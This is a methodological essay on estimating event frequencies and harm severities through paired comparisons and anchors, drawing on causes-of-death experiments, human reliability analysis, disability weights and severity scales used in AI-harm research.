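The best way to test these methods is to have people judge events whose true frequencies are on record. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues did this with causes of death in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978). They had some people in Oregon compare causes and others estimate death tolls directly, then checked both against US mortality statistics. In their data, anchored comparisons are no more accurate than direct estimates, and both are often wrong by a factor of five or more. Researchers have also tested estimates of human error against records, though few of those tests involved comparisons.

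### Comparing causes of death

In the first experiment, 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a well-informed civic group, judged 106 pairs drawn from 41 causes of death. For each pair, they picked the cause more likely to kill a randomly chosen American in the next year and said how many times more likely it was. Five pairs included smallpox, which had killed nobody in the country since 1949. The other 101 had true ratios from about 1.2 to 120,000.

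The students chose correctly 71% of the time and the League members 77%. Averaging the students' results over pairs with similar ratios shows how slowly their accuracy improved:

| True ratio, about | Pairs | Students choosing correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 to 1.6 | 22 | 50% |
| 2 | 11 | 58% |
| 5 | 10 | 75% |
| 10 | 10 | 73% |
| 20 | 11 | 76% |
| 50 | 10 | 80% |
| 100 | 10 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 7 | 86% |
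| 10,000 | 6 | 94% |
| 100,000 | 4 | 96% |

This is a problem for Cooke's method, which needs only one known rate because it assumes that judges choose in proportion to the rates. Under that assumption, if one cause is 100 times as likely as the other, 99% of judges should pick it. Only 82% of the students did, which would imply a ratio of less than 5. The 96% in the last row would imply a ratio of 24 instead of 100,000.

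The averages fit the logarithmic link better. They rise very roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the true ratio once they are converted to positions on the normal curve, so two or more anchors could correct the slope. But individual pairs were far from the average. Car accidents killed 1.4 times as many people as diabetes, and 99% of the students chose car accidents. Asthma killed 920 times as many as botulism, and only 59% chose asthma. From these percentages, Cooke's model would estimate a ratio of 99 for car accidents and diabetes and 1.4 for asthma and botulism, so it would give the larger ratio to the wrong pair.

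The stated ratios were no better. The typical student's ratios were wrong by an average factor of 22.5, and the typical League member's by a factor of 17.6. Both groups also understated large ratios. On the line that best fitted the students' answers, a true ratio of 102,000 corresponded to a stated ratio of about 1,000.

People made these errors even though their answers were largely consistent. Of the 18 sets of three causes for which they judged all three pairs, the typical person ranked 17 without a loop. The groups' average ratios also multiplied correctly. The students considered accidents 26.3 times as likely as stroke and stroke 10.5 times as likely as emphysema, which implies a ratio of 276 between accidents and emphysema, and their average answer for that pair was 269. Yet stroke killed almost twice as many people as all accidents combined, so a test for loops would not have revealed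 their error.

### Adding anchors to the death comparisons

The percentages published by Lichtenstein and colleagues can be used to convert the choices into death tolls for the sets of three, though they didn't do this themselves. In each set, the least and most common causes can serve as anchors, and the calibration equation then gives an estimate for the cause in between.

Of the students, 88% ranked hepatitis above whooping cough, 75% ranked leukemia above hepatitis and 94% ranked leukemia above whooping cough. On the Case V scale, hepatitis falls 65% of the way from whooping cough to leukemia. Whooping cough killed about 15 Americans a year and leukemia about 14,600, so the logarithmic link gives an estimate of 1,300 hepatitis deaths, compared with the actual 677.

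Leaving out the set with smallpox, 17 such estimates are possible. Here are five of them:

| Anchors | Cause estimated | Estimated deaths a year | Actual deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| flood, homicide | syphilis | 410 | 410 |
| whooping cough, leukemia | hepatitis | 1,300 | 677 |
| botulism, stroke | emphysema | 1,200 | 21,730 |
| botulism, firearm accidents | asthma | 10 | 1,886 |
| emphysema, stroke | all accidents | 1.8 million | 112,750 |

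The estimate for accidents would exceed the number of Americans who died of all diseases, because the students ranked accidents above stroke, the upper anchor, and the line has to extend past it. In another set, the anchors were vitamin poisoning and lightning, and the students split evenly on which killed more. With almost no distance between the anchors, the line is nearly vertical, and the estimate for botulism exceeds the population of the world.

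In a second experiment, other students estimated the death tolls of the same causes directly. One group started from the true toll of car accidents and the other from that of electrocution. The table shows the median factor by which each of the three sets of estimates missed the true tolls. The last row shows the same error for a guess that ignores the judges and puts every cause halfway between its two anchors on a log scale.

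| Method | Median error, as a factor | Within a factor of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons with two anchors | 5.6 | 10 of 17 |
| Direct estimates, starting from car accidents | 4.7 | 12 of 17 |
| Direct estimates, starting from electrocution | 5.1 | 13 of 17 |
| Halfway between the anchors | 3.3 | 12 of 17 |

The comparisons used two known values, one on each side of the answer, but were slightly less accurate than direct estimates with one known value. They were also less accurate than the halfway guess, although that guess benefits from sets in which the anchors are close together. A scale with only three items is very fragile. A full design with 20 items and four well-spaced anchors would avoid absurd results like the botulism estimate, but it couldn't correct the students' belief that accidents kill more people than strokes do.

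### Direct estimates of the same causes

The second group of experiments included 74 students, who saw all 41 causes in one alphabetical list and could revise their answers until the whole set looked right. Lichtenstein and colleagues dropped four students with extreme answers and averaged the others' answers with geometric means, which limit the influence of very large numbers.

The students overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. Those who started from car accidents estimated 379 deaths a year from botulism, which actually killed 2 people, and 25,900 from heart disease, which killed 738,000. Their estimates changed from too high to too low at around 800 deaths a year. Lichtenstein and colleagues call this pattern the primary bias.

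The students also made errors unrelated to how common a cause was, which the researchers call secondary bias. They thought that homicide killed more people than suicide, although it killed fewer, and that floods killed more than asthma, although asthma killed nine times as many. Relative to the general pattern, they overestimated accidents, tornadoes, floods, pregnancy and cancer, and underestimated diabetes, tuberculosis, asthma and smallpox vaccination.

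High correlations can hide errors of this size. The logarithms of the average estimates correlated with those of the true figures at 0.89 in one group and 0.91 in the other. But the death tolls ranged from 1 to 1.7 million, so anyone who knows that cancer kills more people than lightning will get a fairly high correlation. The median estimate in the car-accident group was still wrong by a factor of about five. The correlations that Comer and colleagues found for nuclear tasks call for the same caution, because the error probabilities there also span several powers of ten.

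### Anchoring bias

Lichtenstein and colleagues told one group of students that 50,000 Americans a year died in motor vehicle accidents and the other group that 1,000 died by electrocution. Both figures were close to the truth. The first group gave higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes of death, typically about twice as high. For causes that killed fewer than 20 people a year, its estimates were roughly three to five times as high.

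Anchoring bias occurs when people start from a number they have seen and don't move far enough away from it. Judges don't need to see any numbers for anchor items, because the analyst uses the items' known frequencies only after the judging is over. A judge choosing between asthma and botulism therefore has no number to start from. If the analyst told judges the anchors' probabilities, the bias could affect their judgments.

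Asking for ratios can also reintroduce anchoring. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest that people may have used their own first answer as a starting point. Students gave an average ratio of 4.3 for the first pair of causes. In similar experiments on the frequency of words and occupations, people gave ratios of 116 and 265 for the first pairs, and they understated large ratios less. This evidence is only suggestive, because the experiments differed in topic as well as in starting pair.

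Anchoring bias can also arise when no item has a known value and experts estimate the anchors directly. Any number they have recently seen may shift their estimates of the anchors, and therefore all the estimates that depend on them.

### What a calibration curve can remove

Lichtenstein and colleagues fitted a curve to each group's estimates, showing the average answer for a cause of any true frequency. An analyst can correct an estimate by reading the curve backward. If people typically answer 2,350 for causes that kill 7,400 a year, the analyst replaces an answer of 2,350 with 7,400. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggested that this kind of statistical correction might be the best remedy for the primary bias.

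The table does this for six causes, with the answers of the car-accident group. The corrected figures are approximate.

| Cause | Actual deaths a year | Average estimate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 90 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 | none |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 6,200 |
| All accidents | 112,750 | 86,537 | 1.3 million |
| All cancer | 328,000 | 47,523 | 640,000 |
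| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 300,000 |

For the 14 causes that killed more than 10,000 people a year (excluding car accidents, whose toll the students knew), the correction reduces the median error from a factor of about 7.5 to about 2. This test favors the correction because the curve comes from the same data.

The correction can't fix errors specific to one cause, and it sometimes makes an estimate worse. The raw estimate for accidents was nearly right because the students exaggerated accidents but underestimated common causes, and the two errors canceled out. Removing only the second error leaves an estimate 12 times too high. The correction also keeps the causes in the same order, because the curve always rises. The students thought cancer killed more people than heart disease, and the corrected estimates still rank cancer higher.

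For rare causes, the curve is almost flat. The typical answer was about 190 for a cause that killed one person a year and 380 for one that killed 90, so a twofold difference between answers corresponds to a ninetyfold difference in frequency. The lowest point of the curve is about 185. The estimate for lightning was close to the truth but is below that point, so it has no corrected value.

Anchored comparisons have the same limits, because the calibration equation is also a rising curve that depends only on an item's position. It can stretch a compressed scale, but it can't change the order of the items. For example, 58% of the students ranked tornadoes above asthma, although asthma killed about 20 times as many people, and calibration can't correct that ranking. Extra anchors would reveal such errors only for the anchors themselves, which would appear as points far from the fitted line.

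A curve from one topic may not suit another, either. When Lichtenstein and colleagues repeated the comparisons with 100 pairs of English words, stated ratios rose almost exactly in proportion to true ones but were about twice as high. Stated ratios were somewhat compressed for 95 pairs of occupations and most compressed for causes of death. The researchers suggest that this reflects experience. People read thousands of words a day but encounter few deaths, and those they hear about aren't a representative sample.

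### Errors that judges share

Adding more judges would have reduced random noise, but it would not have removed the specific errors that different groups shared. After removing the general trend, Lichtenstein and colleagues found that the students' errors in the comparisons correlated 0.90 with the League members' errors. For the two groups who estimated death tolls directly, the correlation was 0.91.

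To find out where the misconceptions came from, the researchers counted the deaths reported in a local newspaper on 184 days of one year. The newspaper reported 9.6 times as many homicides as suicides, although suicide was more common, and no deaths from diabetes or breast cancer. They also asked 61 students how often they had heard about each cause or known someone who died of it. Measures of this kind accounted for roughly 40 to 65% of the variation in the specific errors. An analyst with such data could adjust for publicity as well as frequency, but would need many items with known values to estimate the size of the adjustment.

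People also seemed to underestimate deaths from common conditions that are usually not fatal, such as asthma. They may have thought about the chance that someone with asthma dies of it instead of how many deaths asthma causes. Judges of AI outputs could make a similar mistake if they think about how often an output leads to harm but ignore how often it appears.

Warning people about these biases didn't help. Lichtenstein and colleagues explained the effects of publicity and vivid memories to 30 students before they judged 31 pairs, most of which earlier participants had judged badly. These students did no better than a control group of 22. The researchers then showed people the earlier average answers, told them that all were seriously wrong, and asked for better ones. About 54% of the new answers from people who had received the explanation were closer to the truth, compared with 52% from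 those who hadn't.

### Why rare events look too common

Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005), in *Judgments of Risk Frequencies*, tested four explanations of how people decide which of two risks is more common. They used German statistics on Lichtenstein's causes of death, on types of cancer and on infectious diseases. Two explanations predicted people's choices best:

- **Recall:** people count the cases they remember among their family, friends and acquaintances.
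- **Regressed frequency:** people keep a roughly accurate record of how often they encounter each risk, but noise in memory pulls their estimates toward the average.

The other two did less well. In one, people rely on how familiar a risk's name is, and in the other they use the typical frequency of its category, such as natural hazards or diseases.

Regressed frequency produces the primary bias even without newspaper coverage. Suppose the average risk kills 1,000 people a year and people's estimates keep only 60% of each risk's distance from that average on a log scale. A risk that kills 10 people then seems to kill 63, and one that kills 100,000 seems to kill about 16,000. The order is still correct, and two anchors would restore the original figures exactly.

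Anchors help less if people judge frequency by recalling cases. Most people don't know anyone who died of botulism or of a lightning strike, so they can't tell which kills more people by counting the cases they remember. Students also know few people old enough to have had a stroke, so an analyst who calibrated students' judgments on accidents and infections would still get strokes wrong.

The two leading explanations predicted choices almost equally well, and both accounted well for the accuracy of direct estimates. This suggests comparing and estimating draw on the same knowledge, which would explain why people make the same mistakes in both. Hertwig and colleagues also found that paying people for accuracy didn't make them more accurate, so the errors probably didn't come from lack of effort.

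### Tests against records of human error

Testing these methods against records of human error is closer to their original use. *Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods* (Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues, 2008) reviews the main studies, including one by Bernhard Zimolong in which judges ranked tasks by difficulty.

Zimolong had 48 people run a simulated factory under 12 conditions, which varied in whether good work earned a bonus, whether there was a second urgent task, and how often the machines needed maintenance. An error was a machine breakdown that happened because the participant hadn't stopped the machine for maintenance in time. Judges ranked the 12 conditions by how hard they thought the task would be. They also used the success likelihood index method (SLIM), in which judges weigh the factors that affect performance and an analyst uses known values to turn the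 resulting index into a probability.

The judges' ranking of the 12 conditions had a correlation of only 0.38 with the ranking by actual errors. With so few conditions, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.8, so this is weak evidence that the judges knew anything about the order. They had expected the second task to matter most, but the bonus and the maintenance schedule had larger effects. SLIM's estimate of the overall error probability was still close to the observed value (0.037 versus 0.029), so a good overall estimate doesn't show that the scale underneath it is sound.

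Boring and colleagues caution that the judges weren't experts in the methods or in the factors they were weighing. They also note that participants could finish more parts by keeping a machine running, so some of the apparent errors may have been gambles. That would make the ranking harder to predict for anyone thinking about mistakes.

Barry Kirwan ran a larger test in the 1990s, with 30 analysts and 30 tasks, nearly all of which had error rates from plant records or simulators. Ten analysts used each of three methods, THERP, HEART and JHEDI. In all three, an analyst looks up a basic error rate for a type of task and adjusts it for conditions such as time pressure, without making pairwise judgments. About 77% of the analysts produced estimates that correlated significantly with the recorded rates, and 72% of all estimates were within a factor of ten.

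That is a useful but not very demanding standard for comparisons to meet. The average estimates from untrained students in the car-accident group were also within a factor of ten for 27 of the 39 death tolls (69%), though averaging removes some noise and so gave the students an advantage over single analysts. Kirwan's test also covered mostly routine maintenance tasks, and Boring and colleagues doubt that its results apply to operators responding to an accident.

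### When agreement is circular

When researchers have no records, they often check one method against another, which can be misleading. In a European exercise in the 1980s, fifteen teams analyzed the same tasks at a German nuclear plant, mostly with THERP and SLIM. The two methods agreed well, partly because some teams had used THERP's figures as the anchors for SLIM. Boring and colleagues point out that nobody compared the estimates with actual performance.

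The teams' probabilities for the same error also often differed from each other by several powers of ten. The organizers eventually gave every team the same precisely defined error to quantify, a failure to notice that a valve hadn't closed. The estimates moved closer together but still varied considerably, partly because teams using THERP took their figures from different tables.

The agreement that Comer and colleagues found between comparisons and direct estimates has a related weakness, since the same instructors supplied both.

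### A simulator test

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and its partners later compared predictions with performance more carefully. In the NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014), 14 licensed crews dealt with simulated emergencies at a research center in Halden, Norway, while 13 teams of analysts predicted how likely the crews were to fail at 15 tasks. The people who assessed the predictions didn't see the crews' results until the assessment was finished, and the staff who analyzed the crews' performance didn't see the predictions.

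One task was to find and isolate a leaking steam generator. All 14 crews did this in the simple version, but only seven did in the harder version, where radiation indicators had also failed. But several of the teams estimating failure probabilities gave low values to the hardest tasks. Many ranked the tasks incorrectly, and some gave very similar probabilities to tasks of very different difficulty. Estimates for the same task varied widely between methods, even though every team had the same detailed description.

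Some analysts had correctly identified what would cause trouble for the crews but didn't raise their probability estimates to match. The NRC also found that no method was consistently cautious, which undermines the common practice of treating certain methods' estimates as safe upper limits. The study shows that incorrect ordering is a problem for established methods too, but it didn't test SLIM or paired comparisons, so it can't show whether they would have done better.

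The study also shows that a small test provides little information about rare failures. If 14 crews all succeed, the true failure probability could still be as high as 19% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). The crews' results could therefore show that an estimate for a hard task was far too low, but they couldn't distinguish a failure probability of one in 100 from one in 10,000 for an easy task.

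### Does success on known items carry over?

If an analyst leaves out each anchor in turn and the others predict it well, this shows that anchored comparisons work for items with known values. Whether they work equally well for the remaining items is disputed. *Forecasts or fortune-telling* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) describes a 25-year argument about a similar step in the Classical Method, which combines experts' estimates by giving more weight to experts who do well on questions whose answers the analyst already knows.

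Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe object that the test mainly rewards skill at expressing uncertainty. Someone who knows little about the subject but gives sensibly wide ranges can outscore a specialist who is more accurate but overconfident. Cooke, who developed the method, replies that the weights are meant to reward calibration, and he sees no reason why people who are well calibrated on the test questions would be less so on the real ones.

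Cooke's reply is reasonable for a general skill such as judging one's own uncertainty, but less convincing for anchored comparisons, which depend on knowing about the particular items. Causes of death with good statistics may also get more attention than those without, and judges' errors vary with that attention. The students would have passed a test on floods, syphilis and homicide, which gave an almost perfect estimate, but failed one on botulism, asthma and firearms.

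Rae and Alexander find limited support for choosing experts as judges. They consider it plausible that experts deserve special trust about local causes they understand well, such as how a particular machine fails. Major accidents are different because they are rare and their causes are often poorly understood. Rowe and George Wright reviewed eight studies that compared experts with ordinary people on questions of risk, and none measured whose estimates were more accurate. A study of insurance underwriters found them only marginally better than other people at some judgments of mortality, even though such judgments were part of their job.

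Rae and Alexander concluded that good elicitation methods and using several experts improve estimates. They found no evidence that complicated ways of processing the answers work better than simple ones.

### Is comparing better than naming a number?

A comparison contains less information than a pair of numerical ratings. If two items seem equally harmful on average, the judges' choices split evenly, and a small error in the observed percentage becomes an error in the estimated distance between the items. Suppose *N* judges compare the two items, another *N* rate both, and the difference between a judge's impressions of the two items has the same spread, σ, in both tasks.

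- The difference between the average ratings has a standard error of σ/√*N*.
- The observed proportion has a standard error of 0.5/√*N*. Near the middle of the normal curve, the proportion changes by 0.4 for each σ of distance, so the error in the distance is 0.5/0.4, or 1.25σ/√*N*.

Comparisons therefore need about 1.6 times as many judges (1.25 squared) to be equally precise. The disadvantage grows quickly when the items are further apart, because nearly everyone then makes the same choice:

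| Distance between the items | Comparisons needed to match one pair of ratings |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 |
| 1σ | 2.3 |
| 2σ | 7.6 |
| 3σ | 69 |

In practice, ratings and comparisons don't have the same noise, because people use rating scales differently. Comparisons are more precise for similar items if ratings have at least 25% more noise. For items 3σ apart, ratings would need more than eight times as much noise for comparisons to be more precise. So comparisons suit items that are hard to tell apart, such as two drafts of one answer, while ratings or estimates work better for harms that differ by several powers of ten.

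This calculation covers only random noise. In the experiments on causes of death, shared misconceptions mattered more, and they affected both methods. A majority of the students picked the more common cause in 81 of the 101 pairs. The average direct estimates put 81 pairs in the correct order in one group and 83 in the other, and most of the pairs they got wrong were the same ones. Lichtenstein and colleagues found that the stated ratios were less accurate than ratios calculated from the direct estimates when the true ratio was below 10, and more accurate when it was above 10.

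Earlier evidence had looked better for relative judgments. In 1972 Judith Selvidge had five people rank accidents and crimes by frequency and then estimate how often they happened. They ranked the events fairly well but estimated their frequencies poorly. Selvidge proposed a scale marked with familiar events, much like a set of anchor items. Lichtenstein and colleagues liked the idea but warned that the markers must be events that people already rank correctly. An analyst can check this for the anchors, since their frequencies are known.

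In 1983 Embrey and Kirwan compared direct estimation, paired comparisons and SLIM for assessing human reliability, and the results favored direct estimation. They found that the direct estimates had some accuracy, and concluded that the other two needed further development and a better calibration method.

Comparisons also take more of the judges' time. Van Dorp advises limiting a session with experts to one or two hours. Comparing every pair of 20 items requires 190 judgments, which leaves about 38 seconds for each in a two-hour session. An expert who estimated the 20 probabilities directly could spend up to six minutes on each.

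## Can severity be measured on an absolute scale?

Analysts who put severity on a scale have to choose and defend a zero and a unit themselves, because they have no recorded values to use as anchors. Death statistics proved that students who thought homicide killed more Americans than suicide were wrong, but no statistics can prove someone wrong for thinking that forgery is a worse crime than smuggling.

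### The seriousness of crimes

Thurstone, in *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927), asked 266 University of Chicago students to underline the more serious offense in each of the 171 possible pairs of 19 offenses. They placed all four sex offenses above every property offense. The scale he derived from their votes reproduced those votes fairly well. For example, it predicted that 83% would call seduction worse than forgery, and 82% did. (Seduction, then a crime in many states, usually meant getting a woman to have sex by falsely promising marriage.) For a few pairs, the prediction was off by 8 or 9 percentage points.

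Thurstone's scale measured how serious the students judged each offense to be, and he allowed that the students might be quite wrong by some objective standard. He set the zero at vagrancy because the students considered it the least serious offense, and he used the spread of their judgments as the unit. He left the numbers off his chart of the results.

### Why expected harm needs a true zero

On Thurstone's scale, forgery scores 1.56 and seduction 2.27. Suppose a city has 100 forgeries and 75 seductions a year, and the police want to know which does more harm in total. Multiplying the number of cases by the score gives 156 for forgery and 170 for seduction.

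But a zero at vagrancy implies that vagrancy does no harm. If it is really one unit worse than harmless, every value on the scale should be one unit higher:

| | Cases | Total with vagrancy at 0 | Total with vagrancy at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgery | 100 | 156 | 256 |
| Seduction | 75 | 170 | 245 |

Now forgery does more harm, although the students' choices fit both columns equally well. The order changes once vagrancy is more than 0.57 units worse than harmless, and we can't tell from the data whether it is.

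Probabilities have the same effect as the case counts. Adding a constant *c* to every severity adds *p* × *c* to the expected harm of an event with probability *p*, so expected harm rises more for likely events than for unlikely ones. Calculating expected harm therefore requires severities on at least a ratio scale. The unit matters less for ranking, because doubling every severity doubles every total, but it becomes important for comparing the harm with the cost of preventing it.

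### Disability weights

Epidemiologists face this problem because they combine illness and death in one measure. The Global Burden of Disease study measures the years of healthy life lost to each disease. For deaths, it counts the years of life lost. For illness, it multiplies the number of people living with a condition by a disability weight, which runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a loss of health equivalent to death. A weight of 0.05 makes 20 years with the condition equal to one lost year of life.

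According to *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments*, a panel of ten health experts supplied the first large set of weights in 1996. For *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury* (2012), Salomon, Vos and colleagues surveyed the public instead. They interviewed 13,902 people in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, mostly face to face, and surveyed another 16,328 volunteers from 167 countries online.

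Each question described two imaginary people in everyday language and asked which was healthier. Most people answered 15 questions about randomly chosen pairs. In the household surveys, Salomon and colleagues used only conditions that could plausibly last a lifetime, so that people wouldn't confuse how bad a condition was with how long it lasted. They analyzed 379,492 answers with probit regression, which is essentially Case V.

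That produced an interval scale of 220 conditions. To place it between 0 and 1, Salomon and colleagues asked some of the online volunteers about "population health equivalence". Haagsma, Maertens de Noordhout and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people*, who later reused the survey, describe the question:

- The first health program prevented 1,000 people from getting an illness that kills quickly.
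- The second prevented 1,500, 2,000, 3,000, 5,000 or 10,000 people from getting an illness that isn't fatal but causes a particular health problem for life.
- Which program produced the greater overall health benefit?

If someone judges preventing 5,000 cases of an illness to be as good as preventing 1,000 deaths, the illness has a weight of 0.2. Salomon and colleagues estimated weights for 30 conditions this way and used them to anchor the weights of the other conditions, using a calibration equation like the one for error probabilities but with a logit link.

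The choice of link matters here too. Suppose five conditions are equally spaced on the comparison scale, and the mildest has a weight of 0.01 and the worst 0.86. A logit link gives the three conditions between them weights of 0.05, 0.20 and 0.55. A linear link gives them 0.22, 0.44 and 0.65. Salomon and colleagues chose the logit because earlier evidence suggested it suited the distribution of disability weights. The logit also rules out any condition worse than death, since it can't produce a weight above 1.

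The finished weights include 0.005 for mild anemia, 0.406 for a moderate episode of depression and 0.756 for acute schizophrenia. Weights like these allow expected harm to be measured in years of healthy life. Suppose a chatbot caused six months of moderate depression once in every 100,000 conversations. Each person affected would lose about 0.2 years of healthy life, for a total of about two years per million conversations. But a stolen password or a lost job has no disability weight, because the scale covers only health.

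### How far people agree

Salomon and colleagues found that people in very different places gave similar answers. Each survey's scale values correlated at 0.9 or higher with those from all the surveys combined, except in Bangladesh, where the correlation was 0.75. These figures are slightly inflated, because the combined data include each survey's own answers. But the values from the online volunteers, 93% of whom had higher education, also correlated at 0.89 with those from the Tanzanian sample, which had the least schooling. Haagsma and colleagues later surveyed 30,660 people in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden, and found correlations between countries of 0.86 to 0.94.

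This is good evidence that people in different countries order health problems similarly and space them in roughly the same way. They could still disagree on the zero or the unit, because stretching or shifting one set of numbers doesn't change the correlation. Salomon and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't ask the trade-off questions in the household surveys, so they can't say whether people in different countries would trade illness against death at the same rate.

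### The weak link is the trade-off question

The trade-off questions worked poorly when Haagsma and colleagues put them to the general public. Raising the number of people spared an illness from 1,500 to 10,000 should have made the second program much more attractive, but it increased the share choosing that program by only 12 percentage points among people with the least education and 19 among those with the most. The answers also differed little between mild and severe conditions. Haagsma and colleagues suspected that many people answered at random, and concluded that the questions may not be suitable for online surveys of the public.

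They therefore put their European results on the 0-to-1 scale by fitting a curve to the weights published in 2012. Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues (2015), in *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study*, also set aside the new trade-off answers. They pooled comparisons from nearly 61,000 people but anchored them with the trade-off answers from the first online survey. The spacing of the conditions therefore comes from a large and varied group, but the zero and the unit come from some of the highly educated volunteers who took one of that survey's four versions.

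The trade-off question also gives little information about mild conditions. If someone still prefers preventing 1,000 deaths to preventing 10,000 cases of a condition, we learn only that they give it a weight below 0.1. In the 2012 study, 58 of the 220 weights were below 0.05, so those 58 depend heavily on the link function and the statistical model.

Ock, Ahn and colleagues (2016), in *Estimation of Disability Weights in the General Population of South Korea*, show how much the anchoring can matter. They scaled the same conditions in four ways:

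1. They added "full health" and "being dead" to the items people compared, and set these to 0 and 1.
2. They anchored the same comparisons with trade-off questions.
3. They had people rate conditions from 0 to 100.
4. They used the standard gamble, in which people choose between living with a condition for life and a treatment that will either cure them or kill them. The highest risk of death they accept gives the weight.

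The table compares the results with the 2012 weights for a mild infection and for terminal illness with medication.

| Method | Mild infection | Terminal illness | Ratio | Conditions with weights below 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 global weights | 0.005 | 0.508 | 102 | 85.5% |
| Comparisons including death and full health | 0.111 | 0.733 | 6.6 | 30% |
| Comparisons with trade-offs | 0.232 | 0.376 | 1.6 | 98.6% |
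| Ratings from 0 to 100 | 0.221 | 0.637 | 2.9 | 22.3% |
| Standard gamble | 0.208 | 0.443 | 2.1 | 85.0% |

The second and third rows use the same comparisons, and the weights in both rows have a correlation of about 0.80 with the global ones. Yet a year of terminal illness is as bad as 6.6 years of mild infection in one row and 1.6 years in the other.

Ock and colleagues preferred the version without trade-offs because it was simple and separated mild conditions from severe ones best, but neither advantage shows that the ratios between its weights are right. The weights are derived from the predicted probability that people choose one item over another, and that probability depends on how noisy their judgments are. The anchors are also badly placed, since nearly everyone should agree that a healthy person is healthier than a sick one, and near-unanimous choices give little information about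 how far apart two items are.

### Is a blind person unhealthy?

The 2012 weights soon attracted criticism. Mathers and Stevens (2013), in *WHO methods and data sources for global burden of disease estimates 2000-2011*, list some of the odder results. Complete deafness had about the same weight as mild neck pain. Severe intellectual disability was rated less serious than urinary incontinence, and heroin dependence worse than terminal cancer. The weight for blindness had fallen from 0.60 in the older set to 0.195, which cuts the estimated burden of blindness by two-thirds even if the number of blind people stays the same.

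The health economist Erik Nord blamed the word "healthier". People don't usually call someone who is blind or uses a wheelchair ill, so they may pick that person as healthier even if they would hate to be in the same situation. Salomon and colleagues had deliberately asked about health instead of welfare, arguing that welfare depends more on a person's surroundings, such as whether their country has disability insurance, so judgments of it would vary more between societies.

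Mathers and Stevens tested Nord's explanation by predicting each condition's weight from a description of its effects on mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, mood and thinking. For 32 long-term impairments that people might not regard as ill health, the 2012 weights were significantly lower than predicted. The older weights had no such gap. The World Health Organization (WHO) then used the predicted weights in its own estimates for several impairments, including 0.338 for blindness and 0.281 for complete deafness. But these figures partly reflect the analysts' own judgment, because they wrote many of the descriptions themselves and added effects on thinking to severe hearing loss.

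Salomon and colleagues had a different explanation for some of the low weights, which was that the short descriptions had left out important problems. They rewrote 30 of them for the 2015 revision:

| Condition | What they added | 2012 weight | 2015 weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete deafness | difficulty communicating and relating to people | 0.033 | 0.215 |
| Treated spinal injury below the neck | incontinence | 0.047 | 0.296 |

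Respondents were still asked who was healthier, so the missing details explain most of the problem with deafness. They don't explain the result for blindness, which kept its old description and had a weight of 0.187, far below WHO's figure. So Nord's objection is stronger for blindness than for deafness.

One added detail multiplied a severity by more than six, a larger effect than most differences between countries. Severity ratings of AI harms may also depend heavily on which details the description includes. "The chatbot revealed a user's address" and "the chatbot revealed a user's address to an abusive former partner" would presumably be far apart on any scale, and the first description leaves judges to imagine who received the address.

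The 1996 panel used a method called the person trade-off. *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)* explains that one form of it compares the value of extending the lives of healthy people with that of extending the lives of people with a disability. Critics called this unethical, and participants in a later European project refused to use it. The newer question compares preventing deaths with preventing illness, so nobody has to say whose life is worth more.

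### How recent studies fix the severity of AI harms

Recent studies of AI harms and harmful online content mostly anchor their scales with examples or verbal labels. *PluriHarms* used a question about the weather in Seattle as its example of 0 and a request for help trafficking children across borders as its example of 100. Participants rated everything else according to their own values. The zero makes sense because asking about the weather harms nobody. But the instructions don't define what would be half as bad as the top example, and the scale has no room for anything worse, such as help starting a pandemic.

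Other studies rate harm on a scale with only a few steps. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) had people rate on a five-point scale how harmful they found AI-generated images and how harmful they thought others would find them. *The Body as Status* (2026) rated fitness videos and reported an average severity of 2.44 for videos about the body and 2.47 for those about exercise, with thresholds of 1.5 for low harm and 3.5 for high harm. Such averages make sense only if every step on the scale represents the same increase in harm.

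*AI Harmonics* (2025) recommends using only the order of severity levels. In its example, a minor inconvenience has a severity of 1, a financial loss 2 and bodily harm 3. The reason given is that people may agree on this order without agreeing that the two steps are equal. This precaution is sensible, but it rules out calculating expected harm. Multiplying these numbers by probabilities would treat three minor inconveniences as equal to one bodily injury.

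*Protecting Young Users on Social Media* (2025) sorted harmful videos shown to young users into low, medium and high severity, and found that low-severity videos were the most common on every platform. But we can't tell from these categories whether all the mild videos together do more harm than the few severe ones. The categories only rank the videos, so a severe video could be twice as bad as a mild one or a thousand times as bad.

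None of these scales has a unit that is meaningful outside its own study. A 4 on one five-point scale can't be compared with a 70 on a hundred-point scale, and neither can be converted into injuries, money or years of life. Researchers could estimate conversion rates with trade-off questions, such as how many people would have to lose $1,000 to a scam before it was as bad as one person developing severe depression.

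### Does likelihood leak into severity?

A judge who is asked "which is worse?" may choose the harm that seems more likely to happen. If so, multiplying severity by probability counts probability twice. Suppose two harms are equally severe but one is 100 times as likely, and judges therefore rate it ten times as severe. The calculated ratio of expected harms will be 1,000 instead of 100.

*PluriHarms* has some indirect evidence that this happens. Its participants rated prompts linked to direct and immediate dangers, such as self-harm and crime, higher than those linked to psychological or social harm. They may have done so because immediate dangers seemed more likely to occur. But physical injury may also seem more severe than embarrassment, and the study can't distinguish the two explanations because it didn't vary likelihood separately.

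The disability surveys suggest that judges consider facts that the question leaves out. Salomon and colleagues suspected that health professionals judging a condition also consider the illnesses that usually accompany it. They had similar doubts about the high weights for drug dependence. Unlike most of the descriptions, those for drug dependence named drug use as the cause, and people may have thought of related illnesses or disapproved of the behavior. Judges of AI harms could likewise rate an injury as worse because the chatbot lied, or as milder because the user was partly to blame.
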